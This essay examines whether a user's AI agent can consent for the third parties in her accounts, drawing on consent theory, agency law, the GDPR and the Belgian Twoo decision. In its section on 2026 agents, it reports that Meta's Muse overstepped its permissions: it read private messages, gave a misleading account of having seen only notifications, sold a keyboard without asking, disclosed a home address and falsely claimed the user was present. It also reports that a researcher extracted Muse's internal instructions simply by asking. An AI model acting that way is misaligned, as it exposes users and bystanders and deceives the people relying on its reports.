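# Can a user's AI agent consent for other people?

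## Consent, authority and other people's information

A personal AI agent is software that carries out tasks for one person through that person's own accounts. It can read mail, look up contacts, make bookings, pay for things and send messages. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) compares ordinary language models to copilots, which produce content on request, and AI agents to autopilots, which act towards a goal with little human supervision. An agent needs information to act for its user, and much of the information in anyone's accounts, including nearly everything in an address book, is about other people.

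A third party here is a person whose information the agent shares, other than the user, the company that provides the agent, or the recipient of the information. The user has installed the agent, given it access and told it what to do. Third parties have done none of this, and most have never dealt with the agent, so the question is whether the user's permission can count as theirs. People passed on one another's addresses and news long before there were computers, but an agent can pass on far more. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) worry in particular about assistants that carry information out of the setting where it belongs. In their example, which concerns the user's own data, an agent that books a medical appointment may need to share her medical history with the clinic but should not share her financial information. An agent can also share information about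 her relatives where it doesn't belong.

Suppose Ana tells her agent to organise her mother's seventieth birthday. The agent can upload Ana's contacts to an invitation service, which will write to the guests. It can send a caterer family messages in which relatives have said what they cannot eat, along with a number of other things. It can also send photographs to a printer for an album and book rooms through a travel account that Ana shares with her husband. Ana is happy with all of this, but nobody has asked her mother, her husband, the people in the address book, the relatives who wrote the messages or the people in the photographs.

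It is easy to confuse three questions about such a case: whether the third party consented, whether the sharing was lawful or permissible without consent, and who is responsible if it was neither. An act can be permissible without consent. For example, a doctor who treats an unconscious stranger in an emergency ordinarily does nothing wrong, even though the stranger hasn't consented.

### Consent as a power over one's own claims

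In *Defective Normative Powers*, Renzo (2022) begins with somebody who is late for a flight and asks to borrow a friend's car. Until the friend agrees, the traveller has a duty not to take the car, and the friend has the matching right. By agreeing, she temporarily waives that right and releases the traveller from the duty. Philosophers call this a normative power, an ability to change what people owe one another by intending the change and, on many accounts, communicating that intention. Promising is another normative power, but it creates a duty instead of removing one. In *Consent*, Dougherty (2021) calls the kind of consent that releases people from duties "permissive consent".

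Renzo says that a person's consent can release others only from duties they owe to that person, and not even from all of those. Taking a friend's car with her consent might still be wrong, for example, if the trip is unimportant and her family badly needs the car that week. Her consent removes her own complaint but not her family's.

Renzo argues that people should have the power to consent because it lets them shape their own lives. They can have surgery, or have a neighbour come in to water the plants, without being wronged. The power also protects the person who receives consent, who needs to know what she may do without wronging anybody. If Ana could waive her aunt's claims simply by deciding to, the aunt would lose the control that makes the power worth having.

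The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* entry, which deals mainly with medicine, gives three conditions for valid consent: the person must be competent to decide, have adequate information, and decide voluntarily. Simmons (1998), in *Consent*, adds a limit on what people can consent to, since most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to become a slave, however freely someone entered into it. Consent also depends on how the act is described. An aunt who gave Ana her telephone number so that Ana could ring her has agreed to calls from Ana, but that doesn't settle whether she has agreed to anything involving an invitation company, and the number doesn't show the terms on which she gave it.

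There must also be an act of consenting, though philosophers disagree about what the act is. On the mental state view it is enough to waive the claim inwardly, while the behavioural view also requires one to communicate the waiver, or at least try to. Renzo tests the two views with a father who watches on a security camera as his estranged son is about to take money from his car. The father cannot reach him, does not want him to become a thief, and so silently consents. Renzo thinks the consent works, but admits that others will judge the case differently. He takes a position between the two views, on which consent in the full sense requires the giver to have the right state of mind and the receiver to be sensitive to it. Without that sensitivity, consent is defective and something remains, such as a duty to explain or apologise. An agent that would upload the aunt's number whether or not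 she minded seems to fall short of this standard, even if she had privately agreed.

None of these views counts "she wouldn't mind" as consent. In discussing what doctors call presumed consent, the Stanford Encyclopedia entry distinguishes tacit consent from a prediction that someone would consent. A patient who watches the nurse approach with a syringe and does not protest has consented tacitly, because by convention her silence means agreement. Saying that a patient would have agreed if asked is a prediction, which may help to justify what the doctor does but does not mean that she made a decision.

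### The chain of authority

Put this account of consent together with an elementary thought about delegation, and an argument follows:

1. Whatever authority a user's agent has to act for her, it has from the user.
2. A user can pass on only those powers that she has.
3. So the agent can waive a third party's claim only if the user could have waived it herself.

The conclusion is conditional because it leaves open whether Ana could have waived her aunt's claim. It establishes only that the software makes no difference.

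The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, supports the first premise. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American common law, an agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from what the principal (here the user) has conveyed to it, that the principal wishes it to act as it does. This authority extends to acts that the instruction implies and to acts necessary or incidental to its purpose. Open Casebook, a collection of free law textbooks, gives the example of a mechanic asked to fix a car's brakes. He hardly needs separate permission to use a half-inch socket, but it would be odd if he took the request as permission to open a laboratory for new braking technology. "Organise my mother's seventieth" is a broad instruction that may well cover dealing with caterers and printers whom Ana never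 mentioned, but even a generous reading of it is still an interpretation of Ana's wishes.

Strictly speaking, the software is not an agent in this legal sense. *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs* (Kleinberger, 2011) holds that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as a go-between, and calls "electronic agent" an oxymoron. In Europe too, according to *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?* (Rida, 2025), an AI agent has no legal personality and is a technical means of expressing someone's will. Its click binds the user only if it stays within the mandate she gave. Other writers find the comparison with human agents more useful. Kolt uses agency law to analyse what can go wrong when people delegate to AI, while *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai) finds that the technical idea of an agent only partly matches the legal one.

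The dispute makes little difference to the first premise. If the software resembles a human agent, it has only the authority Ana granted it, and if it is an instrument, it has no authority of its own and its upload is Ana's. Either way, the aunt has granted it no authority. The premise does need a qualification, because the American Law Institute allows two or more people to appoint one agent as coprincipals. If Ana and her husband had both set up the software to act for them, its authority would come from both.

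Rules that attribute a machine's acts to somebody help to establish who acted and who must answer for it, for instance if the caterer sends a bill, but they don't establish whether the aunt consented. The European Law Institute's *Guiding Principles for Automated Decision-Making in the EU* (2022), which are proposals by a private association of jurists, attribute an automated decision to the system's operator. The model law on automated contracting from UNCITRAL (2024), the United Nations' commission on trade law, deals with systems that form or perform contracts. In a background paper, UNCITRAL (2024) noted the worry behind such rules, that it may be hard to trace an autonomous system's acts to the will of a particular party.

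Kleinberger advises lawyers that "Is X an agent of Y?" is usually a bad question, and that a better one specifies the consequence at stake. His example is Mr Jaggers in *Great Expectations*, who delivers money for Pip's unnamed benefactor but refuses to carry Pip's thanks back. Jaggers is an agent for the first purpose but not the second. Likewise, Ana's software may do everything needed to order a cake in her name and still have no authority to release anyone from a duty to her aunt.

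The second premise is old. Under a Roman legal maxim, nobody can transfer to another a greater right than he has. Under a related American Law Institute rule, an individual can act through an agent only if she would have the capacity to do the same thing in person at that moment. This rule concerns legal competence, such as being of age, rather than rights over other people's affairs, so it supports the premise only by analogy. The analogy is good because the reason behind the rule is that acting through someone else should not enlarge what a person can do to others.

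An AI agent can have abilities its user lacks, but the user can give it only the authority she already has. Similarly, a passenger who cannot drive can hire someone who can, and she can let him use her car because it is hers. The distinction between ability and authority matters more with AI agents than with drivers because an agent can read ten years of family messages in a few minutes, which the user could never do.

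A more serious exception is apparent authority, which lets someone bind a person who never authorised him. It applies only where an outsider reasonably relied on the words or conduct of the person being bound. The Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction from an American federal appeals court, rules out any case that rests solely on the supposed agent's behaviour, so the aunt herself would have to have said or done something. Roles create a different kind of exception. *The Scope of Consent* contrasts an individual's power to consent with that of an official who grants permission for a new house, whose power belongs to the office rather than the person. Guardians and appointed health-care agents have this second kind of power, known as proxy consent, but someone doesn't gain it by being a person's niece or having her phone number. Guardians and health-care agents fit the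 premise well enough, because they hold the power they exercise.

### The objection that the information is about the user too

The argument seems to treat the aunt's messages as belonging only to the aunt, and Ana has good reason to object. The messages arrived on her phone, and they are about her mother, her childhood and a party she is giving. The photograph of her parents on a beach is part of her own past, and she very likely took it. If Ana needed permission from everyone concerned before she could talk about these things, she could hardly talk about her own life, because almost everything that matters in a life involves other people. She would lose some of her ability to shape her life as she wishes, which is the value Renzo uses to explain consent. *The Power of Consent* (Healey 2016) likewise explains the significance of consent by people's interests. If the aunt's consent matters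 because of her interests, Ana's interests must count for something too.

This is the best objection to the argument, and it is partly right. Ana has her own interest in this material, and any account that treats her as a mere custodian of her relatives' secrets is wrong. But the objection would refute the conclusion only if it established that Ana's interest gives her the power to waive her aunt's claim, and it doesn't establish this. When two people each have a claim over the same thing, one can give up her own, but the other's remains. The objection does cast doubt on whether the aunt had a claim against this particular sharing in the first place. She may have none, for example, against Ana telling a friend that the family is gathering in June. In that case Ana needs no waiver, because she is free to talk about her own life.

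So the objection doesn't defeat the argument, but it narrows the cases to which the argument applies, possibly by a lot. How much depends on what claims people have over information they share with others, and a general rule for that is hard to find. Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, that information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from, helps somewhat. Ana and her sister might discuss an uncle's drinking without wronging him, but it would still be inappropriate to mention it in an email to a caterer, even though it is equally part of Ana's life in both settings.

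### Three ways in which a user's word might be enough

The third party may have authorised the user. If the aunt has told Ana to pass her dietary needs to whoever is cooking, Ana can convey her aunt's consent, and the only remaining question is how far that consent extends. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry reports that bioethicists are wary of giving a doctor general permission to do whatever he thinks best, and that they usually prefer consent to specific things. Using an AI agent may also require further permission. Under the American Law Institute's rules, an agent may appoint a subagent only if she has actual or apparent authority to do so. Suppose the aunt trusted Ana to choose which of her remarks the caterer should see. If handing that choice to an AI agent is like appointing a subagent, Ana needs her aunt's permission for that too, but she doesn't if the AI agent is an instrument,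 like a telephone. The instrument view is more convenient for Ana, but it fits badly when the software does the choosing.

Alternatively, the user may have her own right over shared material. Each holder of a joint account may have the right to use it, and under the doctrine of common authority in American search law, one occupant can sometimes let the police into a shared home. Here Ana's husband has authorised nothing, and Ana is exercising her own right. The question is whether that right covers what the agent does with the account, including anything the account discloses about him.

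Finally, consent may have been unnecessary, either because the third party had no claim against the sharing or because some other consideration outweighed that claim. Such cases are better described as not needing consent than as involving implied or presumed consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry discusses the policy of taking organs from the dead unless they had opted out. Defenders of the policy can argue that the benefit to the recipient overrides the consent right, without claiming that the dead agreed.

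These differences matter when somebody objects. If Ana relies on her aunt's authorisation, the aunt can withdraw it, and under the American Law Institute's rules the revocation takes effect once the other person has notice of it. If Ana relies on her own right to use the travel account, her husband's objection does not by itself end that right. If consent was unnecessary, an objection is another consideration, perhaps a heavy one. An agent that records only "user approved" keeps none of the information needed to tell these situations apart.

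### How the GDPR arranges the matter

In the European Union, legislation covers much of this. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the AI Act, the Union's general law on AI systems, leaves the handling of personal data mainly to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Personal data are any information relating to an identifiable living person, called the data subject. A single message can have several data subjects. If Ana's aunt writes that her brother has diabetes and that Ana should ring him, the message is about all three of them, and the regulation does not make any one of them its owner. The controller is whoever decides why and how to process the data, and processing includes nearly anything one can do with data, such as storing or forwarding them.

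A controller needs a legal basis, and the GDPR recognises six:

- the data subject's consent;
- necessity for a contract to which the data subject is a party, or for steps that she requests before entering one;
- necessity for complying with a legal obligation;
- necessity for protecting someone's vital interests;
- necessity for a task in the public interest or for the exercise of official authority;
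- legitimate interests, which require no consent but must survive a balancing against the interests of the data subject.

A controller needs a further justification for health data, such as the uncle's diabetes. The regulation does not cover purely personal or household activity by individuals, an exclusion lawyers call the household exemption.

Consent is one of six legal bases for processing personal data under the GDPR, so a company that lacks the aunt's consent has not necessarily broken the law. If the company relies on consent, the GDPR requires a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of the data subject's wishes. These conditions are close to the philosophers', and they leave the decision to the person the data are about. When Ana's agent ticks a box, it indicates Ana's wishes, and it could indicate her aunt's only if the aunt had authorised Ana.

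The possible controllers for Ana's birthday are Ana herself, the agent's provider, the invitation service, the caterer, the printer and the travel company. Each one that is a controller and falls under the regulation needs a basis for its own processing. A basis that covers the caterer's use of personal data while it prepares the meal may not cover an invitation service that wants to keep the addresses.

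## Personal AI agents in 2026: what they can share and what users are told

Companies now sell agents for errands like Ana's. Meta launched one called Muse in the United States in September 2026. The announcement, *Introducing Muse* (2026), gives the example of a dinner party, for which Muse can suggest the menu and remember friends' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations. Those restrictions are facts about third parties, who may have shared them with the user years before she had an agent. OpenAI has recently released a competing line of "always on" agents called dots.

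### What the agents can reach and when they ask

Muse runs on a dedicated computer for each user in Meta's cloud, with its own browser. SiliconANGLE lists email, calendars, and financial, health, fitness and smart-home apps among the services Muse needs to connect to. The user chooses which services to connect and whether Muse can send email or only read it. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), she can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. A separate program called Sentinel stands between Muse and the internet. When Muse proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or refers it to the user.

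Meta says that Muse checks with the user before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. Executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small step may start approving without thinking, so Muse goes ahead with lower-risk tasks that the user has already authorised. Once a user has given Muse access to her email, reading a relative's message is presumably one of these tasks.

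The Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard*, an Associated Press report from October 2026, compares Muse with dots. Dots also run on their own cloud computers, and they work inside ChatGPT and workplace services such as Slack and Microsoft Teams, where much of the information is about colleagues. A user can stop dots and ChatGPT from sharing memory, but this doesn't automatically delete what the agent has already received. The report does not list the actions that dots take without asking. For apps connected to ChatGPT, OpenAI describes an "Always ask" setting, under which ChatGPT asks before it reads anything or makes changes, and an "Allow read actions" setting, under which it can read without asking. These ChatGPT settings indicate OpenAI's general approach but may not be the exact rules for dots.

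An agent gets most of its third-party information through read access. A user can reasonably worry less about this than about write access, because an agent that only reads cannot spend her money or delete her files. But Veronica Rivera, who works on security and privacy at Georgia Tech, told the Associated Press that an agent with access to a user's inbox or texts also takes in messages from friends and relatives, who may never have agreed to it. Ana's email provider already had her aunt's messages, but for the purpose of delivering them.

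The technical standards that connect agents to other services do not fill this gap. In *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) examine the most widely used standards, including the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic developed, and find that they establish no framework for consent. The Model Context Protocol treats authorisation as optional. Developers who include it use OAuth, a system that gives an app limited access to an account without revealing the password. An OAuth permission records that the account holder gave the agent access, but nothing about the other people whose information is in the account.

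### Pages about people who don't use Muse

Karan Joshi, an independent security researcher, obtained Muse's internal instructions by asking it in the ordinary chat to copy out its own files, and shared them with WIRED. Tom's Guide's *Meta Muse can keep files on people who have never used it* summarises WIRED's report. The instructions describe an hourly process that can create "a page for every person in the user's life", including relatives, colleagues and even people the user follows. A page can have sections on facts about the person, her history, what she has in common with the user, and ways to strengthen the relationship. Muse is supposed to leave gaps rather than invent details. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), which also draws on internal instructions, reports that Muse maps contacts who don't use it and shares anonymised insights across its system.

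The instructions are good evidence of how Meta set up the software, but they don't show what any user's pages contain. When the Tom's Guide writer asked her own Muse what it knew about her, it gave a sparse answer. Meta's explanation of the feature is reasonable as far as it goes. Its examples are recognising that an invoice comes from the plumber who worked on the user's bathroom, and remembering which flowers her spouse likes. An assistant that couldn't remember such details would not be much use. Meta also says that other users and their agents cannot access the data on a user's machine, and Tom's Guide stresses that the instructions are not evidence of a single giant profile of each non-user.

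The user can tell Muse to forget something, disconnect a service, or opt out of having her interactions train Meta's models. Later in 2026, Meta plans to offer a version encrypted with a key that only the user holds, so that Meta cannot read the data. The announcement mentions no comparable controls for the people described in the pages. Encryption would stop Meta from reading the page about Ana's aunt, but Meta also couldn't find or correct that page if the aunt asked, so she would have to rely on Ana.

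Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc., says Meta's AI agent, Muse, read his messages although he had chosen not to share them. He was messaging his podcast co-host about new iPhones when Muse suggested that the conversation would make a good column. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission* reports that Muse also flagged a message from his editor. Muse's explanation was that it had seen only notifications, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data*, Aten found that it was syncing his Messages database and had reached row 187,462. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that this requires the user to enable both an Apple security setting and a Messages connector. Aten denies granting those permissions, and the reports don't settle who is right. The answer matters less to his co-host and editor than to Aten, because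 even if Stone is right, only Aten agreed to let Muse read their messages.

### The sale of Matt Robb's keyboard

Matt Robb, who reviews consumer technology in Toronto, let Muse sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace in late September 2026. According to the Associated Press, Muse agreed to a sale on its own and gave the buyer Robb's home address for the pickup. When the buyer arrived outside the house late at night, Muse messaged him "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, although Robb wasn't there and knew nothing about it.

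He later learned that the disclosure resulted from an "always allow" permission he had granted when he first connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address. He had assumed that Muse would still check with him before accepting an offer or sharing the address.

The address was Robb's own, so this failure primarily concerned his authority as the user. Under the American Law Institute's test of reasonable belief, a human assistant told to sell a keyboard and given a pickup address might well have authority to give a buyer the address. But the assistant could hardly think he was free to arrange the visit without telling Robb, or to say that Robb was at home. Muse also seems to have suggested that Robb would take $100 less than his minimum price for another item. That case is simpler because it went against his instructions, and Meta acknowledged the error. Robb's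 experience shows how a permission granted at the start can cover a later disclosure that the user expected to decide on himself, though one user's experience can't tell us how often such things happen.

A better prompt might have prevented the episode. If Muse had asked Robb whether to give this buyer his address for a pickup that night, he could have refused. But if he had a flatmate (the report doesn't say whether he lives with anyone), the address would be hers too, and Robb's answer would not be her consent.

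Robb wouldn't necessarily need her permission for every sale. People who share a home give its address to buyers and couriers all the time, and their flatmates ordinarily have no grounds to object. She would have much stronger grounds if a stranger came late at night while she was alone, or if she was keeping her address from a violent former partner. An agent working from Robb's Marketplace profile probably wouldn't know about the former partner, though Robb probably would.

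### What the terms ask of users

Meta's announcement tells the user that she decides how much access Muse gets, and it doesn't mention asking anybody else. Other providers' documents also refer mainly to the user's own data. An April 2026 copy of the terms for connecting Claude, Anthropic's assistant, to outside services says, "You authorize Claude to access your data on those services", and adds that the user's permissions on the service determine what Claude can access. "Your data" here seems to mean whatever the user's account can open, which will include other people's messages. A June 2026 copy of OpenAI's *Privacy Policy* for Europe describes collecting "personal data relating to you", but a message from Ana's aunt also relates to the aunt, regardless of whose account it is in.

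Meta's privacy policy does mention other people. In August 2026, ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, recorded wording that covers "content and messages you or others exchange with these features". The features include AI that performs actions. Gizmodo quotes a similar passage about information that "you or others" send to Meta's AI. It is unclear whether this wording covers the aunt, who has written only to Ana. Either way, Meta is announcing what it does with data, not asking for her agreement, and she has little reason to read the privacy policy of a product she doesn't use.

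Two clauses in the terms for other Meta products deal with other people more directly. The Meta AI Verification Terms, in a copy from July 2026, require users who supply photographs to improve AI images of themselves to promise in the contract that the photographs "do not include or otherwise incorporate any other person(s)". A user who uploads a picture with her sister in it breaks that promise to Meta, but her sister has not agreed to anything. In the same paragraph, the user waives certain claims under biometric privacy laws in Illinois and Texas. The waiver covers claims "brought by you or on your behalf", so its wording does not cover the sister's claims.

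The other clause is in the supplemental terms for Meta's devices, in a copy from March 2026. It makes the owner responsible for other people who use the device, including "for their consent to and compliance with these Supplemental Terms". The owner is expected to make sure the others agree, or to be held responsible if they don't. That would make little sense if the owner's own acceptance already counted as their consent.

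In March 2026, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that Meta acquired, changed its terms to make users solely responsible for their agents' actions and omissions, according to *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions*. This may settle whether the user or Moltbook bears a loss. It cannot take away any claim against either of them by a person whose information an agent has posted, because she is not a party to that contract.

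Suppose an agent's terms required Ana to promise that everyone in her accounts had agreed. The promise would give her a reason to ask them, and anyone who said yes after a proper explanation would have consented. If she didn't ask, the promise would be false. The provider might then be able to recover from Ana what it had to pay her aunt, but the aunt still wouldn't have consented. Under the chain of authority, Ana's agent can waive her aunt's claim only if Ana has the power to waive it, and a promise to the provider doesn't give her that power.

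Such clauses still have some merit. Ana knows her aunt and the provider doesn't, so it makes sense for Ana to ask for her aunt's consent. This works for a photograph of two people, but much less well for ten years of mail from several hundred people, especially when the user bought the agent to save effort. If a provider knows that hardly any users will write to that many people, it has little reason to believe those who promise they have.

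### What regulators have said

In the United States, where Muse launched, recent proposals focus on protecting the user. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that the companies behind agents should owe users a duty of loyalty, meaning their agents should act in the user's best interests without undisclosed conflicts. They also describe the AI AGENT Act, Senator Mark Warner's June 2026 discussion draft, which would prohibit agents from benefiting at the user's expense. Rules like these might stop an agent from steering Ana to an expensive caterer because the agent's provider earns a commission. They wouldn't stop it from sending Ana's uncle's medical history to the caterer if that helped with the party, because the agent's loyalty would be to Ana.

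The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has paid more attention to people other than the user. *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its report on agentic AI, says that a personal assistant might need information about third parties the user interacts with. It also warns of "invisible processing", where people don't know that an organisation is using their information and so can't exercise their rights. An organisation must be open with people even if it has no direct relationship with them, and when it collects their information from another source, it must tell them within a reasonable period. If an agent's provider is a controller under UK law, it could have to notify Ana's aunt.

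The ICO adds that organisations should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful in future. The ICO was not assessing Muse, but its advice is hard to reconcile with keeping a page for every person in the user's life that starts sparse and fills up over time. A provider might still justify particular entries, such as the plumber's.

The ICO suggests that developers could have an agent ask a human for permission when it needs personal information. It does not say whether a user's permission can count as a third party's consent, or which other legal basis a provider should rely on if it cannot. On sensitive data, it discusses explicit consent, which it thinks will be difficult to obtain unless people have a genuine choice, for example because the service also works without such data. A user can have that choice, but the uncle whose diabetes comes up in Ana's messages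 has no settings to choose from because he doesn't use the service.

The Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD, published 71 pages of guidance on AI agents in February 2026. According to a summary on Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, the AEPD treats an agent as a technical means of processing data. Responsibility therefore stays with the controller or with a processor, a company that handles data on a controller's behalf. Controllers should check whether an agent sends personal data to other companies. The AEPD also endorses clear rules on what an agent may store in its memory, why and for how long, and people's rights to see, correct or erase their data can extend to that memory. There is no view in the summary, or in the ICO's chapter, on whether a user can consent for the other people in her accounts.

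Responsibility is harder to assign for a personal agent than for the AEPD's example of an agent that books an employee's business trip, where the employer would normally be the controller. Ana decided to hold the party and might claim the household exemption for her part in it, but the exemption would not automatically cover her agent's provider. If her agent were Muse, the instructions for the hourly pages would have come from Meta, so Meta would have difficulty arguing that it was only carrying out Ana's wishes. If the GDPR applied, Meta were a controller and the aunt knew about her page, she could ask Meta for a copy.

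## Uploading an address book: the Twoo decision

European regulators dealt with a case much like Ana's contact list several years before she had a personal AI agent. In its *Decision on the merits 25/2020* of 14 May 2020, the Belgian Data Protection Authority fined a social network €50,000 for copying its members' address books and writing to the people in them. The published decision doesn't name the company, but the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, identifies it as Twoo, a Belgian site for meeting new people. The company told the authority that it had 4.5 million active users a month, a third of them in the EU.

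### The "invite a friend" feature

Twoo encouraged members to import their contacts from services such as Outlook, Gmail, Yahoo and Facebook, though they could skip this step. If they went ahead, the mail provider showed them a permission screen, and once they agreed, Twoo copied every address in the book to its servers. Members chose whom to invite only after this. In the original version, Twoo ticked all the names in advance, so a member who wanted to invite two friends had to untick everybody else. Twoo stopped ticking the names in July 2019, after the authority had opened its investigation.

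Twoo collected names, telephone numbers, email addresses and any "other information" mentioned on the mail provider's screen, and it repeated the import from time to time. It kept the details until the member stopped synchronising her address book or deleted particular contacts. If she closed her account or left it unused for two years, Twoo removed the details within three months. The company said that it used them only for invitations and built no profiles from them. The telephone number of someone who had never heard of Twoo could still stay on its servers for years because an acquaintance had an account. If the acquaintance unticked that person's name, Twoo wouldn't send them an email that could alert them to this.

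### Whose consent counts

Twoo mainly argued that it had the member's consent and needed nobody else's. At the hearing, the authority asked whether that consent was also valid for people who didn't use the site. Twoo said it was, because importing the contacts and inviting them served the same purpose. In a later letter, it compared itself to email, messaging and photo storage services, and claimed that in all of them "the data are in the first place of the user himself".

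This is partly right, because Ana's address book shows whom she knows and is therefore information about her too. But as with her messages, her interest in it doesn't let her waive her aunt's claim.

The authority rejected Twoo's argument at paragraphs 68 to 70 of the decision. It held that under the GDPR "only the data subject whose personal data are being processed can give ...", apart from parental consent or a legal mandate. This follows from the GDPR's definition of consent, because Ana's aunt is the data subject for her own telephone number, whoever typed it in. The import and the invitation had a single purpose, but that doesn't change whose wishes the member could express.

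In support, the Belgian authority quoted a 2013 report on WhatsApp by its Dutch counterpart. WhatsApp also uploaded its users' address books, and the Dutch regulator found that users could not consent for the non-users in them "without being authorized by the non-users involved". Only the non-users or their legal representatives could consent. WhatsApp had neither their consent nor any other legal basis, so it breached the Dutch data protection act. That act predated the GDPR, but the Belgian authority considered the two laws' requirements for a legal basis equivalent. The Dutch wording is a little more helpful than the Belgian phrase "legal mandate", because it clearly allows for an aunt who has told her niece to pass on her number.

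The decision came from a regulator, not a court, and Twoo could have appealed against it in Brussels. It still carries some weight outside Belgium, because the Belgian authority led the case under the GDPR's procedure for companies that operate across borders, and according to the IAPP, 23 authorities from 16 other countries declared an interest in it. Only the Dutch authority objected to the first draft. It wanted more use of the EU Court's case law on legitimate interests and questioned whether its own country's 2013 report was relevant to that issue. No authority objected to the revised version. The Belgian authority wrote that "no discussion was possible" on whether members could consent for non-members, although it conceded that one could argue about legitimate interests.

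The ticked boxes also meant that Twoo at first lacked valid consent from the members using the feature. Under the GDPR, a box that the company has ticked in advance does not express consent, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in *Planet49* (2019). Once Twoo removed the ticks, it could lawfully send invitations from one member to another. The change made no difference to non-members, who had not agreed to anything under either design.

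### Using contacts' details without their consent

Twoo's lack of consent did not by itself make the processing unlawful, because the GDPR offers five other legal bases. The company had relied on consent alone, and it turned to legitimate interests only when the authority reopened the case in February 2020 and asked about them. The authority thought that a company could not change its legal basis after processing had begun, but it applied the legitimate interests test anyway. The Court of Justice's test has three conditions, and a controller must meet all of them.

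The controller, or someone else on whose behalf it acts, must first have a lawful interest that is real and specific at the time of the processing. Twoo said it wanted to help members find people they knew, and that members wanted to extend their networks easily. The authority accepted this, but did not decide whether a purely economic interest would have been enough.

The processing must also be necessary, which means that no less intrusive method would serve the interest reasonably well. Twoo had to look at a member's address book to find out which contacts were already on the site, but it did not need to keep the other contacts' details for months or collect an open-ended category of "other information". A member who wanted to invite an outsider could do so through a channel the outsider already used, such as ordinary email.

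Finally, the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the controller's interest. Under the Court's case law, this depends on how serious the intrusion is, how sensitive the data are, who can see them, and what the people concerned could reasonably expect. Twoo argued that it handled only basic contact details, and that everyone knows their friends keep telephone numbers in online services. The authority again cited the retention period and the undefined data, and found against the company.

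This is the least satisfying part of the decision, because the authority had already used those reasons to decide necessity and never really weighed Twoo's point about expectations. A better answer would have been that people expect their friends to store their numbers on a phone, but may well not expect a site for meeting strangers to have them. The authority gives a stronger reason later in the decision, when it says that non-members could not control data that Twoo had already uploaded and used.

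The authority would have allowed a procedure known as "compare and forget", which comes from a 2014 opinion of the Article 29 Working Party, the former joint body of EU data protection regulators. The service briefly reads the address book, checks the numbers against its list of members, shows the user which of her contacts are on the site, and immediately deletes the rest. It must also have technical safeguards to prevent any other use. Twoo could thus lawfully have processed a non-member's number for a moment without her consent. The members it identified would have agreed to this use of their numbers when they joined. That agreement matters on a site like Twoo, since not everybody wants a colleague who has their number to find out that they have a profile.

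The authority would not allow the site to send invitations to non-members. The Working Party had said in 2009 that such a message could count as a personal one, to which the rules on marketing email do not apply, under four conditions:

- nobody puts pressure on the sender or the recipient;
- the company does not choose the recipients;
- the message clearly identifies the sender;
- the sender knows everything that it will say.

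The Belgian authority accepted these conditions for messages between members but held that they were not enough for messages to outsiders. Twoo could not write to outsiders to ask for their consent either, because sending the request would already use their data. This puts platforms in what the IAPP article fairly calls "a near-impossible situation", since the main purpose of such features is to reach people who haven't joined. Twoo stopped sending the invitations in February 2020.

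### The objection that ordinary services would stop working

Twoo had warned that the authority's position would affect many other companies. Gmail and WhatsApp hold their users' address books. Phones running iOS or Android store photographs of other people. Anyone who books a flight for a friend types the friend's details into an airline's website. If each of these companies had to get consent from everyone its users know, Twoo said, this would "undermine the operation of online communication in general".

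The authority first responded that other companies' practices were outside the scope of the case. This is inadequate, because a rule that made email unlawful would be a bad rule even if no email provider was a party to the case. But the authority also said that every provider needs a legal basis for processing non-users' data, that the user's consent cannot supply it, and that the provider's legitimate interest seems the most appropriate one. It cited the Working Party's guidance on moving personal data from one service to another, which allows a new webmail provider to hold a customer's contacts as long as they stay under her sole control and serve her personal needs. The provider may not use the contacts for its own purposes, such as advertising to them.

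This seems to me to answer the objection, because Twoo assumed that the only alternative to the member's consent was the consent of everyone in the address book. An email service that stores the aunt's address so that Ana can write to her does something the aunt can expect and Ana needs. An airline needs the passenger's name to fly him. Neither has to pretend that the user has consented for anybody else. The rule does burden services that want the contacts for their own growth.

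### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The Council, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament should settle its position in February. The law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin confirms in its 24 November update, *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), that negotiations between the two cannot begin until then, so none of the GDPR changes is law yet.

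The amendments summarized in the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026) do not change who may consent. The Commission had wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, but the EU's data protection authorities objected strongly in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 2/2026* (2026). The Council has kept the existing definition, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. A phone number in a friend's address book would therefore still be the personal data of the person it belongs to.

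The more relevant proposal is a new article, numbered 88c by the Commission and 88 bis by the Council, which would let companies pursue the development and operation of AI systems as a legitimate interest. The European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* (2026), which examines the draft of 2 October, points out that "operation" covers what users type into a system, including any information about third parties. It would presumably also cover the contacts a user gives her agent. The piece warns that the legislature would answer the first question of the test in advance for a whole technology, and that this might influence the other two, even though their wording stays the same.

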